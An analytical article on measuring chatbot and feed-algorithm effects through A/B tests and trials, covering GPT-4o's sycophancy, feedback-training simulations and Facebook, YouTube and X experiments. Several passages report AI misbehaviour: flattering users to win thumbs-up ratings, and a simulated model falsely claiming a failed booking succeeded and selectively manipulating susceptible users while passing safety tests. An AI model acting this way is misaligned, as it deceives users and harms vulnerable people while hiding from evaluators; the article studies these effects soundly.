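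OpenAI also didn't measure sycophancy in the A/B test or in its other pre-release tests. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made the company more certain that people liked HH. The thumbs-up ratings were particularly weak evidence of quality because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a reward in training. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should get more in a live test, whether by being accurate or by flattering people.

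Measuring sycophancy wouldn't have required much traffic. Suppose the old version is sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, the rate Anthropic found for Claude, and the new version doubles that rate. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, about 230 guidance conversations per group, each from a different user, would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If guidance makes up 6% of all conversations, as in Anthropic's sample, the developer would have to search about 3,900 conversations per group to find them.

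Building and validating a grader takes more effort, and it requires knowing what to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, so this case was foreseeable. To catch problems that are harder to foresee, it promised to let staff's impressions block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models before launch. Staff will sometimes object to harmless changes, which would delay useful updates, and volunteers may differ from ordinary users.

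An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions, so it can miss a fault they share. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored and described as more balanced, was among those that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding.

Small increases can also add up across releases. Suppose five updates in a row each raise the sycophancy rate by one percentage point, taking it from 9% to 14%. Detecting a single step would take about 13,000 graded conversations per group, so smaller tests would probably miss most of the steps.

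The developer could measure the total with a long-term holdout group, a small random group that stays on the original version while everyone else receives the updates. With a very large comparison group, about 260 holdout conversations would be enough to detect the five-point difference. But the developer has to keep an old model running for months, and the people in the holdout group go without improvements, possibly including safety fixes.

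### Selecting the version that people return to

The choice of HH fits a broader argument about A/B tests. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version brings the most people back selects for anything that increases retention, even if nobody intends this. Being useful brings people back, but flattery or a habit of ending every reply with a question might too.

A simple model shows how this could build up. Suppose a company tests five versions in each round and keeps the one with the best retention, and that retention and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.3 among the versions. On average, the winner's retention is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five, so its expected sycophancy is 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. If each round's versions vary around the previous winner by the same amount, sycophancy would rise by 3.5 standard deviations over ten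 rounds. In practice, noisy measurements of retention would slow this increase, and a limit on sycophancy could stop it.

Lambert offers the best reply to the claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He regards the update as an error in training and evaluation. OpenAI added a reward that was easy to exploit without adding matching tests, and staff naturally trusted a long list of good measurements over a vague feeling that something was wrong. He points out that longer use also raises the company's costs. He also reports, from conversations with leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies, that retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

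This is a good argument against deliberate manipulation, but the selection argument doesn't depend on what anyone intends during training. The people who decide which version to release can favour retention even if the people who train the models never think about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. OpenAI told them it watches this rate because returning users show that the product is useful.

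We can't tell from one release how strongly A/B tests select for sycophancy. Users also preferred HH's responses directly, and its sycophancy probably came mainly from the thumbs-up reward, since a test can only choose among traits that some version already has. Records of many tests would provide stronger evidence. If winning versions were regularly more sycophantic than losing versions of similar accuracy, the tests would be selecting for sycophancy.

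A company can guard against this by rejecting any version that exceeds a fixed limit on sycophancy, however well it retains users, but it may have to give up growth to do so. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

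### Versions that affect each other

Even with the right measures, an A/B test can give a wrong answer if one group's version affects the other group, which statisticians call interference. Shared training data is a likely source of interference in AI products, because some companies retrain their models on users' reactions, in Cursor's case within hours.

Take an invented chatbot that is sycophantic in 4% of conversations. A new version adds 2 points directly. Its conversations also teach the model to flatter more, so retraining on them alone would add another 4 points. Releasing the new version to everyone would therefore raise the rate to 10%. Now suppose the company tests it on half of its users but retrains both versions on everyone's conversations. If the effect of retraining is proportional to the new version's share of the data, it adds 2 points to both groups:

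| Training data | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both groups | 6% | 8% | 2 points |
| Separate for each group | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

With shared data, the test would detect only a third of the increase that a full release would cause. Training each version only on its own group's conversations fixes this, but the company has to pay for two training runs, and each model learns from half as much data. If the new version went to only 1% of users, it might have too little data to learn much.

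Users can also affect each other. If two programmers on the same project have different versions of a coding agent, one agent may delete a test that the other would have repaired. Assigning whole organisations to a version prevents most such effects, but it requires more users, because colleagues tend to do similar work. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the formula for repeated turns multiplies the required number of users by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A test that needed 14,400 independent users per group would then need about 50,000, from roughly 1,000 organisations.

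Shared servers can also cause interference. If the new version writes much longer responses and slows down the whole service, both groups wait longer, so comparing them doesn't show the delay. Giving each group its own servers would reveal it, but would require some spare capacity.

### Algorithms that choose who sees each version

Advertisers often use A/B tests to compare two advertisements. The platform may split its users at random, but within each half an algorithm shows the advertisement to the users it predicts will respond. The two advertisements therefore reach different kinds of people, which the marketing researchers Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call divergent delivery.

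Suppose a company promotes a chatbot with one advertisement about travel and another about homework:

| Advertisement | Clicks by students | Clicks by retired people | Students' share of viewers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11% | 3% | 20% | 4.6% |
| Homework | 10% | 2% | 80% | 8.4% |

The travel advertisement has a higher click rate among both students and retired people, but its overall click rate is much lower because the algorithm showed it mainly to people who seldom click. In the behaviour-rate identity, the shares w(k) differ between the test groups, which random assignment should have prevented.

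A chatbot service that chooses a model for each request could have the same problem. If it sends mostly easy questions to a new model, that model may get better ratings even if its responses are no better.

The solution is to let the algorithm choose the person or request first and then pick the version at random. Both versions then reach the same mix of people, but neither benefits from targeting tailored to it, so the results may differ from those of a normal campaign. An outside advertiser needs the platform's cooperation to run such a test.

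Comparing everyone in the two random halves, including people who saw no advertisement, is also valid. It measures the combined effect of the advertisement and its targeting, but much less precisely. If only one person in ten sees the advertisement, the average effect is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many users.

### Reactions that fade

People may use a new version more at first simply because it is new. Suppose a new chatbot lowers the share of users who return each day by 0.5 points in the long run, but curiosity initially adds 3 points and this extra halves every week. After t days the effect is:

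effect(t) = −0.5 + 3 × 2^(−t/7)

The average effect over the first two weeks is about +1.1 points, so a two-week test would favour the new version, but the effect is negative from day 19. The opposite can also happen when regular users dislike an unfamiliar version until they get used to it.

Analysts can check for a novelty effect by plotting the difference between the groups against the number of days since each user joined the test. As in any A/B test, they should count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who have since stopped using the product. They can also look separately at new users, who never used the earlier version, though new users may want different things from the product than existing users do.

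Waiting for a novelty effect to fade delays the release, and the product may change in the meantime. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so it could have replaced the version being tested before a test lasting several months had finished.

A novelty effect alone is unlikely to explain the GPT-4o case. Users began complaining right after the release, and OpenAI started withdrawing the model within four days, so initial enthusiasm had little time to fade.

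### Users who change their habits

Unlike a novelty effect, which disappears, user adaptation can last and grow. Someone whose chatbot praises every business idea may bring it more ideas and ask friends about fewer of them. Their later conversations then start from different requests, and a short test ends before most of those conversations happen. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

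One way to measure adaptation is to give both groups the same version after a long test. Suppose people who had the flattering version for eight weeks then ask for approval in 12% of their opening messages, and the other group does so in 8%. People write these messages before the chatbot replies, so the current policy can't have caused the difference. If the same kinds of people remained in both groups, the difference must come from the previous eight weeks.

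This design exposes people to a possibly harmful version for weeks. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) argue that users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and be able to choose whether to take part. Volunteers may behave differently from ordinary users, which is one reason to study logs alongside a trial.

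### A four-week trial alongside ChatGPT's logs

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined the two methods. For the logs, they used language-model graders to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, such as loneliness, affection or pet names. They compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, to a random sample of that mode's users. They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses.

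The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The two voices differed only in their system prompts, so comparing them tests the harness rather than the underlying model. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use.

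The October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

Phang and colleagues had earlier reported that people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, after controlling for how long they used the chatbot. As with conversation length in an A/B test, this adjustment can bias the result if the assigned condition affects usage. The engaging voice with freely chosen topics was the most common combination among the heaviest 10% of users. Suppose an appealing voice draws even fairly contented people into heavy use, while only lonely people use text that much. Comparing people with equal usage will then make the voice look beneficial even if it has no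 effect.

The trial found no significant effects, but it could have missed small ones. With about 327 people in each group (text and the two voices), it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between any two groups, before any gain from adjusting for people's initial scores. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so their results for these measures leave out any change during that week. Because more than 60% of the recruits didn't complete the trial, the results may not hold for people who lose interest quickly.

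On average, participants were less lonely at the end but spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues say they would add such a group if they ran the study again.

The trial and the logs gave consistent results about heavy use. In the logs, heavy users' conversations contained more emotional content, and pet names appeared more than twice as often as in the random sample. In the trial, the heaviest users became more dependent and less sociable. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and the change in contact with other people was −0.22.

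This agreement is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it seems, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT in both studies. Participants who had less contact with others at the start tended to use it slightly more. Someone who goes through a break-up during the month may see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. Randomly assigning different daily limits would be a better test, but a strict limit would itself change how people use the product.

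The two studies had different results for voice. In a preliminary set of 398,707 logged conversations, most of the graders found emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, voice users' conversations didn't clearly contain more of it. ChatGPT's messages contained emotional content more often in text than with either voice. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations choose voice, which would mean the difference in the logs came from context mix.

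Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the trial can't rule out other causes. Many participants had to discuss assigned topics, most of them did little more than the required minimum, and nearly 70% had never used voice before. People assigned to a voice could also type, which would make the groups more alike. If voice mainly affects people who choose it freely, a trial like this could underestimate its effect.

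Neither study found that users adapted much. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. In the logs of about 6,000 heavy users over three months, most people's emotional content stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Regression to the mean could have contributed to the declines. People entered the sample by being among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on a particular day, which may have been an unusually emotional day for some of them. The researchers didn't know what else was happening in users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether the model had caused the increases.

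### Feedback from a few susceptible users

If a company trains on user feedback, a small group of users can matter more than an average suggests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a simulation in which other language models played the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings.

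In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, simulated users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible, using descriptions which implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave normally with the rest. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

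An average in an A/B test could hide this kind of targeting or even reward it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the harmful responses raise their thumbs-up rate from 40% to 90% while leaving everyone else's unchanged. The overall rate would rise by one point, so the manipulative version would score higher in the test.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

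The simulation shows that such targeting can emerge, but not that it is common. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and the descriptions gave clearer clues than most real messages would. About six months later, the GPT-4o update unintentionally tested the basic idea in a real product. The thumbs-up reward probably contributed to sycophancy, and OpenAI found that stored memories made it worse in some cases. But OpenAI's published account contains no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases can't show how common such crises were or whether a particular update caused them.

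Finding such effects requires measuring harm among the people most at risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 14,400 users per group would include only about ten such people in each group. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 34,000 users per group, even with a perfect grader. With a real grader, most flags could be false alarms, as with other rare behaviours, so the developer would need people to check the flagged conversations. These are among the most private conversations that users have.

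## Experiments that separate recommendation algorithms from user choice

A social-media platform selects posts for a user's feed before the user has asked for anything, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what people type. The selection depends on how the platform ranks posts, whom the user follows, and what the user has clicked before. These causes also influence each other. The ranking algorithm learns from clicks, people can click only on what they see, and they often find new accounts to follow in the feed.

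Click counts mix the recommendation algorithm's effect with what users would have chosen anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. If this person would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation changed only how they found one. In earlier click counts, recommendations accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity, which probably overstates their causal effect.

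### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to measure how much the recommendation algorithm and user choice each limit the political news that people see from the other side. They worked for Facebook and had data on 10.1 million American users who stated their political affiliation in their profiles. They scored each news story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it, and called a story cross-cutting if it was mainly popular with the reader's political opponents.

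They then followed the stories through three stages. Friends shared a story with a user about 3.8 billion times, a story appeared on the user's screen 903 million times, and the user clicked on it 59 million times. The share of cross-cutting stories fell at each stage:

| Stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
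| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The first two rows are published figures. The others follow from the researchers' estimates, assuming that every story that isn't cross-cutting is like-minded. Ranking made cross-cutting stories 8% less likely than like-minded ones to reach liberals, and 5% less likely to reach conservatives. Liberals were then 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story, and conservatives 17% less likely.

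Bakshy and colleagues conclude that people's own choices limit exposure more than the algorithm does. This is true if those choices include choosing friends. A comparison of only ranking and clicking supports the conclusion for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking.

The main objection is that the stages aren't independent. Facebook ranked stories partly by which websites a user had clicked on before and how much the user interacted with particular friends, so some of the effect of ranking reflects the user's earlier choices. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups. Messing, a co-author of the study, later acknowledged in a letter to *Science* that these recommendations may polarise the network. If so, the first stage, which the study attributes to users, would also include an effect of Facebook's algorithms.

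The researchers didn't change anyone's feed, so their figures describe how much each stage filtered the news in the existing system. People might share and click differently without the ranking. Users who state their politics in their profiles may not be typical, and clicks don't count people who read only the headline.

### Bots that copy a real user

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared a real person's choices with what YouTube recommends to someone with the same history. They took the histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. For each selected user, the experiment worked as follows:

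1. Take 120 consecutive videos from the user's YouTube history.
2. Have four bots, logged in to separate accounts, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same viewing history for all four.
3. Let one bot, the control, watch the user's next 60 videos.
4. Let the other three choose their next 60 videos by a rule. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
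5. Compare how partisan the videos were, using a political score for each channel.

Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the sample, so the researchers deliberately selected 93 of them for the 125 histories used in the experiment. They based the selection on only the first 60 videos in each history, so what people watched in the second half did not affect who was chosen.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control bot. The difference was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference by about 0.003, so 20 more would increase it by about 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 for the political scores. Another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

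Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's interests change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had started with 30 videos or 120. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and their number fell more slowly for bots with the longer history.

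The researchers conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating role. That conclusion depends on treating the control bot's viewing as the user's own preference, but the real user chose those videos while YouTube was recommending others, and may have discovered some of the channels that way. Suppose someone would watch 10% partisan videos on a YouTube without recommendations, but years of recommendations have raised this to 30%. If a bot with this person's history then gets 20% by following recommendations, the comparison would show a moderating effect of ten points and leave out the 20 points that recommendations had added earlier.

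The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that following YouTube's suggestions leads people steadily further to the right. It doesn't show what they would have watched if YouTube had never suggested anything.

A bot also can't react to a title or a picture. If one of the 15 videos on the homepage is far-right, a person with those views may pick it every time, while a bot choosing at random would pick it one time in 15. The recommendations could then be moderate on average and still lead that person to more extreme videos. A bot can't change its opinions either, so the method measures viewing but not beliefs.

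The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the viewing histories came only from desktop computers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their findings to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%.

### Turning off the ranked feed during an election

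An experiment on real users can measure their beliefs as well as what they view. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers randomly assigned consenting users either to keep the ranked feed or to see posts in reverse-chronological order.

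Guess and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. These users also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

However, the ranked feed changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In their experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Readers could easily take that figure as a description of Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

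Bagchi and colleagues examined views of links to more than a thousand news sources in another Meta dataset. After the election, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the criticism. They had acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different if they had compared the ranked feed with something other than a chronological one. That caveat doesn't cover Bagchi and colleagues' objection, which is about the ranked feed itself. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

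The emergency changes don't undermine the random assignment, so the difference between the groups is still the effect of having one feed instead of the other. But the ranked feed was an emergency version for much of the experiment, so the result may not apply to the version people had before or afterwards.

The following rough calculation assumes that the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% from election day, 3 November, and did not affect the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and lowered the ranked feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Even if the changes had been in place for the whole experiment, the ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less without them.

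On these assumptions, the ordinary ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, though by a smaller margin. The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and people may have shared different news after the election regardless of what Meta did to the ranking.

The finding on attitudes is harder to adjust, because if the ordinary ranked feed makes people more hostile and the emergency version did so less, a comparison with the chronological feed in those weeks could miss the ordinary feed's effect.

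### Removing untrustworthy sources

The same project later published a more targeted experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). It first measured the share of content users saw from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation, which was 1.1% for the median Facebook user and 0.1% for the median Instagram user. Exposure was very uneven, with 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of this content.

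For three months around the election, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers, which reduced exposure by about 70%. They found no change on either platform in any of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media.

In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher there, calls the study good science but warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so the figures leave out misleading content that the fact-checkers missed. The emergency measures had already reduced such content in the control group's feeds.

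The Facebook experiment also made a small change, removing about three of the 250 posts that a user viewed each day. A null result for such a small change does not rule out larger effects from a feed full of misinformation. The researchers analysed the heaviest consumers separately and detected no effect, but their estimates for this group were less precise.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

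Platforms usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, such as by replying or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing two timelines for the same person at the same moment removes differences between users, including whom they follow.

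| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 standard deviations |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the political ones less. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the site. An operator that looked only at time spent would have missed the dissatisfaction with political tweets.

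Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the tweets they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked timeline. Nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a more pleasant feed with fewer opposing views. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might find more civil posts from the other side.

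The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them, and those accounts' newest tweets then appear in the chronological one. Milli and colleagues point out that their snapshot doesn't capture this effect.

### Reordering posts without the platform's help

Tests on a live feed usually require the platform's cooperation, as New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to run such tests without that cooperation. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

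Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed on X and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model on the server scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these features counted as polarising. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which delayed the first load by about three seconds for everyone, including the control groups.

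The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. Participants saw an unchanged feed for three days. For the next week, one experiment moved polarising posts far down the feed, while the other added polarising posts that came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own randomly assigned control group.

People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving polarising posts down warmed these feelings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding such posts cooled them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes.

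Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But two separate experiments gave results in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were the cause. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they noticed no effect of the extension.

The experiments show that a certain kind of post affects people's feelings, but they don't measure what X's own algorithm does. The algorithm's effect on those feelings depends on how many more of these posts it shows than some other feed would. Milli and colleagues' audit is relevant to that question, but they defined hostility differently.

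### Turning the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X had designed it. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one of them. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

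Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that tested turning the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and one that tested turning it off for ranked-feed users.

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views.

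If turning the algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the index should have shifted by about −0.12 in the second experiment. Instead, it shifted by +0.02. The gap between those numbers is nearly three standard errors, based on the published intervals and p-values, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The accounts that people followed offer another. Those who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, while those who turned it off kept following the same accounts as before. An invented example, with numbers close to the study's estimates, shows how this makes the two experiments differ. The table gives the share of conservative posts in someone's feed:

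| Accounts the person follows | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen before using the ranked feed | 15% | 18% |
| Chosen after using the ranked feed | 24% | 27% |

Turning the algorithm on eventually raises a person's figure from 15% to 27%, an increase of 12 points. Turning it off lowers the figure from 27% to 24%, a decrease of only three points, because the person still follows the same accounts. These follows are user adaptation, and an experiment that only turns the algorithm off would leave most of that adaptation in place.

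The nine-point difference between the rows is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. It comes from the minority of participants who let a browser extension record their feeds.

People who had actively chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to the algorithm. They were older and more educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that the groups could still differ in personality. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join, then switching half of each group later.

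### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other about whether algorithms affect politics. They changed different things and measured attitudes at different times:

| Study | What changed | When attitudes were measured | Feelings towards the other party | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked or chronological tweets | After each tweet | Colder after ranked tweets | Not measured |
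| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of polarising posts | During and after one week | Changed by about 2 to 3 degrees | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on | After seven weeks | No effect found | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned off | After seven weeks | No effect found | No effect found |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm turned off | Up to three months | No effect found | No effect found |
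| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Untrustworthy sources removed | Around three months | No effect found | No effect found |

Timing explains some of the contrast. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving polarising posts down the feed reduced the anger and sadness people reported while using it, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the survey afterwards. Reactions to single tweets, like those measured in Milli and colleagues' audit, may fade before a survey weeks later.

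What an experiment changes also affects how easily its effects can be detected. A chronological feed replaces the whole ranking, so its effects can cancel each other out. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted one type of post and cut people's exposure to it by 91%, which made a clear effect easier to find.

Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues studied different platforms, and neither group found that turning the algorithm off affected users' attitudes. Both null results could be explained by users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm. This is plausible for Facebook, where most participants had presumably used the ranked feed for years, but nobody has tested it there by turning the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

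Some differences can't be attributed to study design alone, because X in 2023 had a different owner, different users and a different algorithm from Facebook in 2020. Researchers would have to run the same experiment on both platforms at the same time to separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the method.

The studies also use different baselines. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than people's own viewing. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than its chronological feed. Both could be true of a single platform, because an algorithm may show a far-right user milder content than that user would choose and still show the average user more conservative content than a chronological feed would.

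All of these trials changed the feeds of a small share of users, so they miss effects on what people post. If ranking gives angry posts more reach, people may write more of them, and those posts then appear in both the ranked and chronological feeds. This interference could make an algorithm's total effect larger than the difference between two groups of readers.

### Access to platform data

Bagchi and colleagues could check Meta's experiment only because the company had given researchers a separate dataset. By 2024, Meta hadn't updated that dataset for two years. They also note that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency changes are still not public.

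Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, and eligible researchers can get access to data that is already public on the platforms. The Act doesn't let them assign users to different feeds, so for that they still need the platform's cooperation, a browser extension, or a setting that users can change themselves. But a dated record of ranking changes would let outsiders check whether a control group's feed stayed the same throughout an experiment.

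## Investigations of single incidents

When a chatbot or coding agent starts behaving oddly, its developers usually work backwards to a cause from complaints, logs and a list of their recent changes, because they seldom have an experiment that covers what changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such investigations. At each step the investigators ruled out some explanations, though not always as firmly as their conclusions suggest.

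### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI searched for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

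OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so "goblin" could have gone from four mentions per million responses to eleven. The comparison is also before-and-after, so a popular fantasy game could have produced the same numbers without any change in the model.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then sorted its traffic by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style through the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality, a playful and enthusiastic mentor, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

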